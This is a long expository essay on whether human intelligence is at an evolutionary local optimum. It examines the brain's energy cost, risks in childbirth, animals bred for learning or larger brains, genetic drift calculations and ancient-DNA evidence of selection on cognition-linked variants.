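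Changes in behaviour match changes in brain volume only loosely. Tattersall and colleagues note that australopiths were making stone tools before 2.8 million years ago, and that their brains didn't grow at the time or soon after. Spears for throwing and tools with handles did appear during the time of the larger-brained *Homo heidelbergensis*. But Tattersall and colleagues place the start of symbolic thinking around 100,000 years ago, long after our lineage had reached its modern brain volume. Language and teaching could explain much of that change without any change in genes. Selection for better connections in a brain of the same size could also explain much of it. A plateau in skull volume therefore doesn't show that selection for intelligence had stopped.

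## What a better brain costs: energy, birth and animals bred for learning

Human intelligence can be at a local optimum only if a slightly better brain would have left our ancestors with fewer surviving children. Almost every account of why that might be so includes the food a brain consumes and the danger of giving birth to a baby with a large head. Researchers have measured both in people, and have bred fruit flies for better learning and fish for larger brains to see what the animals lose as a result.

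### Twenty watts

An adult's brain runs on about 20 watts, according to *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. That is roughly 410 kcal a day, or four bananas. The brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but takes 20–25% of the energy an adult uses at rest. The brain's share of resting energy is about 8% in monkeys and apes and 3–4% in most mammals, according to *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity*.

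Larger brains cost more, though not quite in proportion. Across mammals, the brain's energy use grows with its volume raised to the power 0.85, as *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* explains:

brain energy ∝ volume^0.85

A brain 100 times larger therefore uses about 50 times as much energy. Whole-body energy use grows more slowly, as body mass to the power of 0.75, so a body 100 times larger needs only about 31 times as much. If a species grew larger and its brain grew in proportion, the brain would take a growing share of its food.

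As a rough estimate, if the same rule held within our species, a brain 10% larger than average would use about 35 kcal more a day, the energy in a third of a banana. That difference in size is about one standard deviation of human brain volume and is associated with about 3.6 more IQ points among living people.

That seems like little energy today, but it might have mattered to a forager. Over a year, 35 kcal a day adds up to about 12,800 kcal, the energy in some 1.7 kg of body fat. A mother who needed that fat to keep producing milk through a hungry season might have lost a child without it. Nobody knows how often this happened, so we can't convert the calories into a loss of fitness.

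The brain takes its largest share of the body's energy in childhood, when children depend on others for food. Estimates of its share in newborns run from about half to 87%. The higher figure comes from older calculations, in which the share falls to 44% by age five. In 2014, Christopher Kuzawa and colleagues used brain scans of glucose uptake and found instead that the share peaks at around age five, when the brain uses about two-thirds of the body's resting energy and more than 40% of all the energy a child uses in a day. A peak at that age is plausible because a five-year-old has a nearly full-sized brain in a body a quarter of adult weight. *Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations* notes that the density of connections between neurons peaks at two to three years and that the brain reaches adult volume at around six.

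Kuzawa and colleagues also found that children gain weight most slowly at the age when the brain uses the most energy. As the brain's energy use falls, weight gain speeds up again until puberty. They concluded that human children grow slowly because the brain uses energy that would otherwise build the body. The two curves match closely, but this does not prove that one causes the other. Evolution could also have favoured slow growth because a small child needs less food from its parents while learning.

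### Where the energy came from

In 1995 the anthropologist Leslie Aiello and the biologist Peter Wheeler asked how our ancestors got enough energy to support a large brain. By their figures, humans use about as much energy at rest as other mammals of the same weight, although the human brain is much larger than theirs, so some other organ must use less. The heart, liver and kidneys do work that a body can't easily cut back, but the human gut is only about 60% of the size expected for a primate of our weight. In their expensive-tissue hypothesis, Aiello and Wheeler proposed that more digestible food, such as meat, allowed the gut to shrink, which freed energy for the brain.

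It depends on two claims. One is that species with larger brains have smaller guts. In 2011 Ana Navarrete and colleagues tested this in 100 species of mammal, including 23 primates. After adjusting for body weight without fat, they found that species with larger brains did not have smaller guts, nor was any other organ that uses a lot of energy smaller. *Physical Activity Protects the Human Brain against Metabolic Stress* treats this as a refutation. The result does refute the idea as a general rule for mammals, but the trade-off could still have happened in one lineage. Navarrete and colleagues also found that larger-brained species carried less fat. Perhaps cleverer animals can find food in bad seasons and so need smaller reserves. Humans don't fit this pattern, because we have large brains and a lot of fat.

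The other claim is that the body's total energy use stays the same. Herman Pontzer and colleagues challenged it in 2016 by measuring how much energy people and apes use in a day. Their subjects drank water containing rare, harmless forms of hydrogen and oxygen, and the speed at which these leave the body shows how much energy it uses. After adjusting for body size and activity, people used about 400 kcal a day more than chimpanzees and bonobos. By the scaling rule above, a human brain uses about 260 kcal a day more than one the size of a chimpanzee's, so the extra energy would be more than enough to run it. Much of the extra energy went to resting metabolism, contrary to Aiello and Wheeler's starting point.

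Pontzer's result is the stronger of the two because he measured energy use directly, while the hypothesis relies on estimates from organ sizes. If he is right, our ancestors did not have to shrink another organ to support a larger brain, but they did have to find more food every day. The difficulty of feeding a larger brain would then have depended on how much food was available and how hard it was to get.

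Evolution can also shrink brains when the energy they use outweighs their benefits. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of bats that hunt in open air. These bats need a lot of food but face few obstacles, and they have smaller brains for their size than other bats.

### Heads and hips

In 1960 the anthropologist Sherwood Washburn described what he called the obstetrical dilemma, in which upright walking favoured a narrow pelvis while larger brains needed a wider birth canal. He thought evolution had resolved it by moving birth to an earlier stage of development, and that this is why human babies are so helpless.

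In 2012 Holly Dunsworth and colleagues offered another explanation, that the mother's energy supply sets the date of birth. Late in pregnancy a woman uses energy at about twice her resting rate, which is close to the most a human body can keep up for months. The fetus needs more every week, and they proposed that birth comes when the mother can't supply any more. Human pregnancy is already longer, and the baby larger, than we would expect for a primate of our size. They also doubted that slightly wider hips would make walking less efficient.

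A caesarean section removes the limit if it is the pelvis, but neither surgery nor plentiful food would completely remove a limit set by the mother's metabolism, because her body can only use food so fast.

Both explanations concern the newborn's brain, which is less than a third of its adult size. A larger adult brain does not require a larger head at birth, since the brain could grow more afterwards. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a longer childhood was much more dangerous for our ancestors than it is now. Slower growth would therefore have made birth easier but increased the chance that a child died before growing up.

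It is still puzzling that selection left so many births dangerous. In 2016 Philipp Mitteroecker and colleagues proposed a "cliff-edge" model to explain this. Larger newborns are healthier and more likely to survive, and a narrower pelvis may also benefit the mother. Fitness therefore rises as the head fits more tightly in the birth canal, then falls sharply once the head no longer fits.

A simplified version shows why some births always go wrong. Suppose that the tightness of the fit varies between births along a normal bell curve, and that fitness rises by a fraction *b* of its peak value for each standard deviation of extra tightness. Beyond the edge, fitness is zero. The population's average fitness is then highest when the average birth is *z* standard deviations short of the edge, where

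φ(z) / Φ(z) = b

Here φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the edge, and Φ(z) is the share of births on the safe side. Moving the average closer to the edge brings a small gain to every safe birth and a disaster to the few that cross over. At the best value of *z*, the gains and losses are equal. These are the results for three invented values of *b*:

| Gain in fitness per standard deviation | Distance of the average birth from the edge | Births in which the head does not fit |
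|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 standard deviations | 0.7% |
| 5% | 2.0 standard deviations | 2.0% |
| 10% | 1.7 standard deviations | 4.5% |

Selection can't eliminate the deaths, because a population with no obstructed births would have smaller, weaker babies. We would therefore expect a steady number of dangerous births at a local optimum. Caesareans save many mothers and babies when the baby's head does not fit through the pelvis, which allows the average fit to become tighter. Mitteroecker and colleagues estimated from a model, not a count of births, that routine caesareans had already increased the share of births in which the head does not fit by 10–20%, for example from 3.0% to between 3.3% and 3.6%.

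Difficult birth is common in other mammals too. *Humans are not unique* (Grunstra, 2026) documents it in 16 of the 19 orders of placental mammals, and in the wild in eight. Whales and sea cows suffer from it although they have no complete bony pelvis. In one wild colony of fur seals, it caused 16% of the deaths of adult females during the breeding season. Among pronghorn, a North American hoofed mammal, it accounted for 7–13%. Nearly one in ten wild spotted hyenas dies giving birth for the first time. Among the Agta, Hiwi and Hadza, three hunter-gatherer groups, childbirth accounts for 10–15% of the deaths of adult women. These comparisons are rough, because human figures usually include other deaths related to pregnancy, and observers miss many births in the wild.

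Pronghorn don't walk upright or have especially large brains, so birth can be dangerous without either feature. Grunstra attributes most of the risk to a trade-off that many mammals share, in which large newborns survive better but sometimes get stuck. Deaths in childbirth among foragers are therefore poor evidence of how much more dangerous our ancestors' intelligence made birth. Still, when a human baby is too large for the birth canal, the head is usually the part that doesn't fit, so larger heads would have made more births fatal. The number of extra deaths is hard to predict from anatomy. Japanese macaques also have a tight fit, yet none of the 112 females in one group died giving birth in 27 years.

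### Flies bred to learn

Human brains and births show the drawbacks of a large brain, but not what would happen if selection favoured better thinking more strongly. Experimenters can test this in animals that breed quickly. Mery and Kawecki (2002), in *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, bred flies for 51 generations under conditions that rewarded good learners. They gave the flies two places to lay eggs, one flavoured with orange and the other with pineapple, and added quinine to one of the two. Quinine tastes bitter to flies but has no smell. Three hours later they gave the flies fresh orange and pineapple places to lay eggs, both without quinine, and raised the next generation only from eggs laid on the flavour that had not been bitter. They switched the bitter flavour between generations, so an inborn liking for orange would not have helped.

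The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within about two dozen generations, flies from all the selected populations learned to avoid the flavour that had been bitter. Kawecki writes in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning* that ordinary flies could reach similar scores with enough training, but the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. The selected flies still acted on what they had learned after three hours, while ordinary flies lost most of the effect within one. They were also better at connecting a smell with being shaken and remembered this better a day later, so selection on one narrow task had improved a fairly general kind of learning.

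*Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress* (Nepoux, Babin and colleagues, 2015) lists three possible reasons why learning might stay mediocre in wild flies: nothing selects for better learning, the population lacks useful genetic variation, or the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. The breeding experiment rules out a lack of variation for this kind of learning, although a later attempt to breed flies that better avoid a smell linked to shaking failed.

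The fast learners also competed less well as larvae when food was short. Mery and Kawecki (2003), in *A fitness cost of learning ability in Drosophila melanogaster*, raised larvae in tubes with larvae of a white-eyed strain and gave them so little food that fewer than half survived. Against this strain, ordinary flies made up about 80% of the survivors, but fast learners made up only about 55%. The larvae had not been through the learning task, so the disadvantage came from having the ability rather than using it.

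When food was plentiful, the fast learners survived from egg to adult as often as other flies, developed at the same speed and laid as many eggs when young. But they aged faster. *Learning ability and longevity* (Burger, Kolß and colleagues, 2008) found that the fast learners' lives were 15% shorter on average and that they laid slightly fewer eggs late in life. Kawecki doubts that this matters much in nature, since wild flies rarely grow old. He considers the weakness in competition much more important.

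Crosses between the selected populations provided evidence against the losses being accidents of breeding from few parents, which can make harmful variants common. Kawecki's laboratory also ran the experiments in reverse. Burger and colleagues report that flies from populations bred for long life learned almost 40% worse when young. *Reduced learning ability as a consequence of evolutionary adaptation to nutritional stress* (2008) describes flies that adapted to poor food and became worse learners. The trade-off therefore runs in both directions, which suggests that some gene variants affect both learning and survival.

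Other species give a more mixed picture. Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019), in *What are the costs of learning?*, bred parasitic wasps to learn quickly and found no loss of lifespan, fat, body size or fertility. But once they stopped selecting for it, the wasps' learning gradually declined towards its original level, which suggests that fast learning had a disadvantage too small for them to detect. In *The quick are the dead* (Madden, Langley and colleagues, 2018), pheasants that were slow to unlearn an association survived longer in the wild. These birds were not bred for learning, so something else about the slow ones may have protected them. The same paper describes male worms bred for better learning that had lower survival but more offspring. Better learning may have raised those males' fitness overall, so a decline in one trait is not enough to show that better learning lowers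 fitness.

### Guppies bred for larger brains

Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013), in *Artificial Selection on Relative Brain Size in the Guppy*, selected for brain size instead of learning. Because they couldn't weigh a living guppy's brain, they let the fish breed, then killed the parents and weighed their brains. They started three separate groups of 75 pairs. In each group, they bred one line from the offspring of the parents with the largest brains for their body length and another from the offspring of those with the smallest.

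*Brain size affects the behavioural response to predators in female guppies* reports that after two generations the large-brained and small-brained lines differed in brain size by 9.0% in females and 7.7% in males. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that by the fifth generation the gap was 15.4% and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons. At the average rate Gingerich estimated from skulls, human brains needed about 9,000 generations to grow by 10%. The guppies responded so quickly because the necessary variants were already present, and *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* traces much of the change to the activity of one gene. This simple change was available to wild guppies, so it is hard to argue that their brains stayed smaller because the necessary variants had not arisen.

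Larger brains made the fish better at some tasks. Large-brained females were better than small-brained ones at learning to tell different numbers of objects apart. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed whether this showed better learning, and *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues, 2013) defended the claim. *A larger brain confers a benefit* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014) later found that large-brained males were faster at learning the way through a maze to a female. But brain size did not predict how 96 females learned a task whose correct answer kept changing.

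The large-brained fish had smaller guts, by about 20% in males and 8% in females, and produced about 19% fewer young in their first brood. In *Large brains, short life*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and Kolm (2019) compared lines whose brains differed in size by 12%. In safe conditions, the large-brained fish lived 22% shorter lives. All these figures compare lines bred in opposite directions, so part of each difference may be a gain for the small-brained fish rather than a loss for the large-brained ones.

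The guppies' smaller guts support the expensive-tissue hypothesis within a single species, although the hypothesis had failed across mammals. In National Geographic's *Scientists breed smarter fish but reveal the costs of big brains*, Aiello said she was concerned about extending the conclusion beyond guppies and wanted similar experiments on mammals such as mice.

Whether a guppy benefits from a larger brain also depends on where it lives. When the researchers exposed the fish to predators, large-brained females survived better than small-brained ones, but brain size made no difference to males' survival (*Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat*). Where predators are common, a large-brained female may gain more from escaping them than she loses by ageing faster. The best brain size would then vary between streams, as we would expect if costs and benefits set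 it, whereas a hard ceiling would be the same in every stream.

### Which costs remain

Many of these costs depend on conditions that have changed for a large part of humanity:

| Cost | Where researchers found it | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| More calories | People | Food removes it for anyone who has enough |
| Slow growth and long dependence | People | Safer childhoods remove much of the danger, but children still grow slowly |
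| Heads too large for the birth canal | People | Caesareans remove most of the danger where women can get them |
| A mother's limited energy in pregnancy | People | Food and care for premature babies help, but do not remove the limit |
| Losing the competition for scarce food | Flies | Food |
| A smaller gut | Guppies | Cooking, milling and other food processing |
| Fewer young | Guppies | Nothing, though many people now want small families |
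| A shorter life | Flies and guppies | Nothing known |

Engineering helps indirectly as well. Heated houses, motors and piped water save energy that foragers spent on keeping warm, walking and carrying.

The old trade-off still partly applies to people in places without emergency surgery. Grunstra cites a World Health Organization estimate that 223 women died for every 100,000 live births in 2020, and many of those deaths were in such places.

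The most troubling drawback is a shorter life. The flies and guppies died sooner even with good food and no predators, and nobody knows why. This may not apply to people, since Deary and colleagues found that those who score higher on intelligence tests in youth tend to live longer. But income and schooling could explain part of that link, and ordinary differences between people may not show what happens when a brain is deliberately pushed beyond its usual range. An enhancement that increased the activity of brain cells would still need long trials before anyone could call it safe.

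None of the drawbacks in the table is a limit on thinking. The brain uses 410 kcal a day, but we can't tell from that figure whether another 100 kcal would improve its thinking. A head that is too wide for the birth canal might contain a better brain. If thinking had reached a hard ceiling, extra food or an easier birth would not improve it. Flies and guppies did improve when experimenters chose which animals bred, the guppies within a few generations and the flies within about two dozen.

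The breeding experiments are good evidence of a local optimum in flies and guppies, but weaker evidence of one in people. Trade-offs also get steeper near a hard ceiling, and a fly, with about 100,000 neurons, may be much further from any such limit than a human, with about a hundred billion. The evidence on energy and birth comes from humans themselves, so it doesn't depend on this comparison. But nobody has bred people for intelligence, so we don't know how much the human brain would improve with more food and a larger head.

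## How chance limits weak selection in a small population

The fly and guppy experiments worked partly because the experimenters selected strongly. In the wild, a slightly better brain may have brought too small an advantage to outweigh chance, which is one way evolution could have stopped short of making humans smarter. Population geneticists can calculate how large an advantage must be to outweigh chance.

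### Most useful mutations disappear

A new mutation starts as a single copy in one person. That person may have no children, and each child has a one-in-two chance of inheriting the copy. In a population of constant size, a copy leaves one copy in the next generation on average. If the number varies only by chance, 37% of new mutations disappear after one generation and about 94% within 31 generations, about 900 years. A 0.1% advantage hardly changes these figures.

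The geneticist Motoo Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived the chance that a new mutation eventually spreads to everyone, which geneticists call fixation:

U = 2s / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

Here N is the number of people who reproduce, and *s* is the advantage that each copy gives, so someone with two copies has an advantage of 2*s*. In a large population U is close to 2*s*, so a mutation with a 1% advantage is still lost 98% of the time. As *s* approaches zero, U approaches 1/(2N), because the population has 2N copies of each gene and, without selection, each copy's descendants are equally likely to take over.

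### Where drift overrides selection

Suppose that a fraction *x* of all copies are the useful variant. Selection raises that fraction by an average of s·x(1 − x) per generation. Drift adds a random change, because the next generation's 2N copies are like 2N random draws from the present ones, and the variance of that change is x(1 − x)/(2N). Averages and variances both build up in proportion to time, so we can compare them directly. The term x(1 − x) cancels, leaving

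selection / drift = 2Ns

Selection and drift are equally strong when *s* is 1/(2N). Below that value, drift overrides selection. N here is the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population with the same amount of random genetic change as the real one. For the commonly used human figure of 10,000, the threshold is 0.00005, equivalent to an average of 2.0001 surviving children instead of 2.

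Kimura's formula shows that the change around the threshold is gradual. With an Ne of 10,000, these are the chances of fixation compared with those of a mutation that has no effect:

| Size of *s* | Helpful mutation | Equally harmful mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000005 (a tenth of the threshold) | 1.1 times | 0.9 times |
| 0.00005 (the threshold) | 2.3 times | 0.3 times |
| 0.0003 | 12 times | 0.00007 times |
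| 0.001 | 40 times | practically zero |

### Why the effective population is so small

Billions of people are alive now, but Ne depends on the population's whole history, especially the periods when it was smallest. If a population has 100,000 people for four generations and 5,000 for the fifth, drift over the five generations is as strong as in a constant population of about 21,000. Ne also falls when a few people have most of the children.

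Geneticists estimate long-term Ne from DNA. Mutation creates differences between people's genomes and drift removes them, so in a species with two copies of each gene

Ne = π / (4μ)

where π is the fraction of positions at which two copies of the genome differ, and μ is the mutation rate per position per generation. If two human copies differ at 0.08% of positions and each position mutates once in 100 million generations, Ne is 20,000. Lewin and Eyre-Walker (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Long-Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, cite that figure for humans. The older estimate of 10,000 came partly from mutation rates about twice as high. Doubling Ne halves the drift threshold to 0.000025.

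Lewin and Eyre-Walker calculated effective population size (Ne) for 120 species, from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for a single-celled *Paramecium*. The median for mammals was 61,000. Ten times as many living animals went with an Ne only 1.23 times as large. Species with a small Ne also had more genetic variation that alters proteins, relative to variation that doesn't, a sign that selection removes harmful variants less efficiently in those species.

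### One small improvement

Suppose that people one standard deviation above average in some mental ability leave 2% more children, and that each copy of a variant adds 0.015 standard deviations. For IQ, that would be about a fifth of a point. The advantage of each copy is then

s = 0.02 × 0.015 = 0.0003

This is six times the threshold for an Ne of 10,000, so selection matters. The variant is 12 times as likely to reach fixation as a neutral one, but its chance is still only about 0.06%, or one in 1,700. With an Ne of 20,000, its chance would be the same, but that would be 24 times the chance of a neutral variant.

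If the actual population (N) is larger than Ne, the chance is lower still, at about 2s(Ne/N), according to the 2021 chapter *Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process*. If 100,000 people reproduced but Ne was 10,000, the chance would be 0.006%. But the mutation would also arise ten times as often as in a population of 10,000, so just as many such mutations would spread over time.

In a population this small, a particular one-letter change to DNA arises only about once in 15,000 generations. If one in 1,700 of these mutations spreads through the population, it would take about 25 million generations, or more than 700 million years, for that to happen. Chance alone could therefore explain why humans lack a small improvement that depends on one particular mutation. This matters less for intelligence, because thousands of variants influence it.

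### Lynch's drift barrier

Drift can also stop a trait from improving. As a trait gets better, each further improvement often brings a smaller gain in fitness. Eventually the gain falls below the threshold, and selection can no longer reliably spread the improvement. The geneticist Michael Lynch calls this point the drift barrier. A trait can be stuck there even though better versions are possible and every step towards them would help.

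*Evolution as a Population-Genetic Process* gives a formula for a single position in the genome that can hold either a better or a worse letter. Over a very long time, a population has the worse letter for a fraction

1 / (1 + βe^S)

of the time, where β is the rate of mutations from worse to better divided by the rate from better to worse. In a species with two copies of each gene, S is 4Ne·s. Suppose that damaging mutations are ten times as common as repairs, so β is 0.1, and that the better letter has an advantage of 0.00005. With an Ne of 10,000, the population has the worse letter 58% of the time. With 20,000 the figure is 15%, and with 100,000 it is almost zero. Two species under identical selection can therefore end up with different traits.

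Mutation rates are the best-known application. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so more accurate copying of DNA should always help, but the benefit of removing the last few errors is tiny. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* reports that rates per letter of DNA are 100 to 1,000 times lower in single-celled organisms with an enormous Ne than in vertebrates, as Lynch's idea predicts, but warns that the idea may not explain differences among mammals, whose Ne varies much less. *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast* raises a more serious objection. In every species examined, the mutation rate was well above the estimated limit set by drift, and in yeast it was more than 3,000 times as high. Selection should have been able to lower it further, so something other than drift may be keeping it up. The estimates depend on assumed values, but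 those alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A drift barrier seems unlikely to explain the limits of human intelligence. Lewin and Eyre-Walker found that large, long-lived species tend to have a small Ne. Apes, elephants and whales are such species, and they evolved some of the biggest brains. If drift were the main obstacle to better thinking, we would expect mice to evolve it more easily than apes. This is weak evidence, because apes and mice also differ in how much a better brain helps them.

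### How long a useful variant takes to spread

A variant that escapes early loss may still take a very long time to become common. Bostrom and colleagues give a figure of 9,200 generations for a recessive variant, one that has an effect only in people with two copies, with a 0.1% advantage. That figure is right if each copy adds a 0.1% advantage, but far too low for a recessive variant.

For the ordinary variant, the frequency rises by s·x(1 − x) per generation. Adding up the generations from x₀ to x₁ gives

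t = (1/s) × ln[ x₁(1 − x₀) / (x₀(1 − x₁)) ]

With x₀ = 0.0001, x₁ = 0.5 and s = 0.001, t is 1,000 × ln(9,999), or about 9,200 generations. For a recessive variant, Kimura's equations give a rise of only s·x²(1 − x) per generation, and the sum becomes

t = (1/s) × { ln[ x₁(1 − x₀) / (x₀(1 − x₁)) ] + 1/x₀ − 1/x₁ }

The extra terms come to 10,000 − 2, so t is about 10 million generations, or 290 million years at 29 years per generation. A recessive variant spreads this slowly because almost nobody benefits from it at first. When the variant makes up 0.01% of the copies of a gene in the population, only one person in 100 million carries two.

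Both calculations leave out drift. In a population of 10,000, a frequency of 0.01% means just two copies. By Kimura's formulas, two copies of the ordinary variant have a 0.4% chance of eventually taking over, and two copies of the recessive one about 0.05%, so recessive improvements are usually lost early. A recessive variant that did take over would not need 10 million generations, because drift would first have to make it common enough for selection to matter. Even a neutral variant that reaches fixation takes only about 4Ne generations on average (Frozen Evolution, *Effective size of the population*), which is 40,000 here.

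Selection that changes from one generation to the next makes a helpful variant more likely to be lost. In an example from Kimura, a variant's average advantage is a tenth of the variance in that advantage. If the variant starts at 1% of copies, it has only a 3% chance of taking over, even in a huge population. For an average advantage of 0.0003, this would require typical swings of more than 5% in either direction, which a variant that adds a fifth of an IQ point could hardly cause. Rapid fluctuations therefore explain the loss of variants with large effects better than the loss of variants with effects this small.

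### The average moves faster than its variants

A variant with an advantage of 0.0003 takes about 7,300 generations, or 210,000 years, to rise from 10% to 50% of copies. Yet the same selection could raise the trait's average by one standard deviation in 2,900 years.

The breeder's equation, R = h²S, shows why. If fitness rises by 2% for each standard deviation, then S, the parents' lead over their generation, is 0.02 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.5,

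R = 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 standard deviations per generation

That adds up to one standard deviation in 100 generations, which for IQ would be 15 points.

The two results agree because selection moves thousands of variants in the same direction. Suppose that each variant has a frequency of 50% and each copy adds 0.015 standard deviations to the trait. It takes about 4,400 such variants to produce a heritability of 0.5. In 100 generations, selection raises the frequency of each by about 0.75 percentage points, while drift with an Ne of 10,000 typically moves it up or down by 3.5 points. The change in any single variant is therefore mostly noise. But drift raises some variants and lowers others, so its effects on the trait largely cancel, while the small increases from selection add up. After 100 generations, selection has raised the average by one standard deviation, and drift has typically moved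 it by only 0.07.

Even variants below the drift threshold can together produce a large change. Kimura cites the geneticist Alan Robertson's result that when selection on each variant is very weak, the total advance is about 2N times the change in the first generation. If the advantage per standard deviation were 0.2% instead of 2%, each variant's *s* would be 0.00003, below the threshold, and the average would rise by 0.001 standard deviations in the first generation. Robertson's rule then allows a total advance of around 20 standard deviations before drift and selection use up the existing variation. Drift would not prevent this advance, but it would take many thousands of generations, and the variants' effects would probably not keep adding up this simply.

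Weak selection on each variant therefore doesn't explain why a trait would stop increasing. If average intelligence rose by less than one standard deviation in the 300,000 years our species has existed, its reproductive advantage must have averaged less than about 0.02% per standard deviation. At 0.02%, people 15 IQ points above average would have had about 2.0004 children each, compared with 2 for people of average intelligence. The average advantage could have been this small because intelligence hardly affected how many children people had, its drawbacks nearly cancelled its benefits, selection kept changing direction, or a strong advantage began only in the last few thousand years.

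The breeder's equation can exaggerate how fast a trait should rise. If well-fed children grew up to be both cleverer and more fertile, clever parents would have more children without passing on any genetic advantage. Heritability may also have been lower among foragers, but even at 0.1 the average would rise by one standard deviation in 500 generations, or 14,500 years, so low heritability alone would not be enough to support the explanation.

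Harmful mutations could also hold down average intelligence, a burden geneticists call mutation load. *Drift-barrier hypothesis and mutation-rate evolution* (2012) attributes the higher rate of harmful mutation in multicellular species to their much smaller effective population size (Ne). But new mutations would have to lower average IQ by 0.15 points every generation to cancel a gain of 0.01 standard deviations.

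### Single variants at a local optimum

Stabilizing selection acts differently on a variant. Suppose the best value of a trait is the present average, and a person's fitness is e^(−0.02d²), where *d* is their distance from that value in standard deviations. Someone one standard deviation away in either direction has about 2% fewer children than someone at the best value. A variant that raises the trait helps people below the best value and harms those above it, and these effects almost cancel.

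Whichever version of the gene is rarer still has a slight disadvantage, because its carriers are a little further from the average. For a rare variant that adds 0.015 standard deviations, the disadvantage is 0.02 × 0.015², or 0.0000045. This is about one-eleventh of the threshold for an Ne of 10,000, so drift mostly determines what happens to the variant. A variant with ten times the effect has a disadvantage of 0.00045, nine times the threshold, and selection keeps it rare. A trait at a local optimum can therefore have thousands of variants with tiny effects and few common ones with large effects. Geneticists find this pattern for intelligence, but a trait that is still rising can have it too.

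If conditions change and the best value rises by half a standard deviation, the advantage becomes 2% per standard deviation again. The same variant then has an *s* of 0.0003, although its effect on the brain has not changed. With a heritability of 0.5, the population closes about 2% of the remaining gap in each generation, or half the gap in 35 generations (about 1,000 years). A population can therefore reach a nearby optimum quickly, even though no single variant becomes much more common.

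Drift and mutation can keep the average from settling at the optimum. In this example, drift would typically leave it within about half an IQ point of the optimum. Mutation can cause a larger gap if it pushes the trait mostly in one direction. In simulations of stabilizing selection, Lynch and Menor (2025, *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection*) found that biased mutation could hold the average away from the optimum by an amount that depended on Ne. They modelled stretches of DNA that never recombine, in which useful and harmful variants interfere with one another's spread. Human chromosomes recombine in every generation, which reduces this interference, so the gap in people may be smaller.

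Selection on a trait like intelligence is therefore hard to detect one variant at a time. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (Akbari, Perry and colleagues, 2026) estimates each common variant's *s* with a standard error of about 0.17%, more than five times the 0.03% in the example. To detect selection this weak, researchers have to add up small changes across thousands of variants.

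## Ancient DNA and selection on cognition-linked genes

Ancient DNA lets researchers add up small changes like these directly, because the remains can be dated. Akbari and colleagues, working with the Harvard geneticist David Reich, analysed genomes from 15,836 people who lived in West Eurasia (Europe and parts of the Middle East) during the past 18,000 years, and from 6,438 modern people. They found that genetic variants associated today with higher intelligence-test scores became more common over the last 10,000 years. If selection for better thinking caused this, human intelligence was still evolving long after brains had reached their modern size.

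### Telling selection from migration

Migration can make a gene variant more common in a region without any selection. Early farmers moved into Europe from the Near East, and herders from the eastern steppe followed in the Bronze Age. Suppose a variant made up 40% of the copies of some gene among the farmers and 10% among the hunter-gatherers already there. In a village with 70% farmer and 30% hunter-gatherer ancestry, its frequency would be 31% (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10), about three times the hunter-gatherer level.

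To allow for this, Akbari and colleagues calculated how closely each person in the sample was related to every other. Then, for each of 9.7 million variants, they fitted the equation

ln[p / (1 − p)] = α + s·t + g

Here p is the variant's frequency in the population where a person lived, t is the date, α is a constant, and g is the deviation expected from that population's relatedness to all the others. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which changes in a straight line over time under steady selection, while p follows an S-shaped curve. If villages with 70% farmer ancestry have a frequency of 31% at every date, then g explains the data and *s* is zero. If the frequency is 31% in the older villages and 40% in the later ones, and other populations show the same rise, then *s* is positive. Time is in steps of two generations, or 58 years, so *s* here is the advantage of having two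 copies of a variant, about twice the per-copy figure used earlier.

The usual measure of evidence for selection was 4.75 times as large as it should be if selection were absent, which could mean thousands of false positives. To find a safe threshold, the team used variants known to affect some trait in living people. Selection can only act on variants that have an effect, so these variants should be more common among the genuine cases. Their share rose with the strength of the evidence and levelled off at about five times their share among random variants. The team set the threshold where the share began to level off.

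By this standard, 479 places in the genome show selection, with a typical *s* of about 0.9%. The four earlier ancient-DNA scans that the team re-examined had each found between 3 and 24 at the usual strict threshold. Directional selection still accounts for only about 2% of all changes in variant frequency.

Few of the strongest cases of selection involve mental traits. The strongly selected variants explain 5.7 times their expected share of the heritability of blood and immune traits, but only 1.0 times for mental and psychiatric traits and 1.2 times for behavioural ones, and the last two are not clearly different from 1. We would expect this if thousands of variants with tiny effects shape mental traits, since selection on each one would be too weak for this test to detect.

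### Adding up the variants

To detect selection that weak, the team used polygenic scores. A polygenic score is the sum of a person's trait-associated variants, weighted by effects that researchers have estimated in present-day people. Someone with two copies of a variant that adds 0.02 and one copy of a variant that subtracts 0.01 gets 0.03 from those two. The team calculated scores for every ancient and modern person and fitted much the same equation as before:

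score = α + γt + g + e

Time is now measured in units of 10,000 years, e is random error, and one unit of the score is one standard deviation among modern people. So γ is the number of standard deviations by which the average score rose per 10,000 years, beyond what relatedness explains. To see how large a trend the method could produce by mistake, they also randomly flipped the signs of the variants' effects 100 times for each trait.

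They ran two more tests. One used only the direction of each variant's effect, not its size, which researchers often estimate badly. The other did not use the scores and measured how well variants' *s* values correlate with their effects on the trait across the genome.

Including the relatedness term can change the conclusion about selection. The height score's trend over time has a p-value of 7 × 10⁻¹⁵⁹ without the term but 0.21 with it, which is no evidence of selection.

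These are some of the traits that passed all three tests:

| Trait the score predicts today | Change in average score over 10,000 years (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Light skin | +1.80 ± 0.10 |
| Household income | +1.12 ± 0.12 |
| Walking pace | +0.87 ± 0.13 |
| Intelligence-test results | +0.74 ± 0.12 |
| Years of schooling | +0.63 ± 0.13 |
| Smoking | −0.68 ± 0.13 |
| Schizophrenia | −0.74 ± 0.12 |
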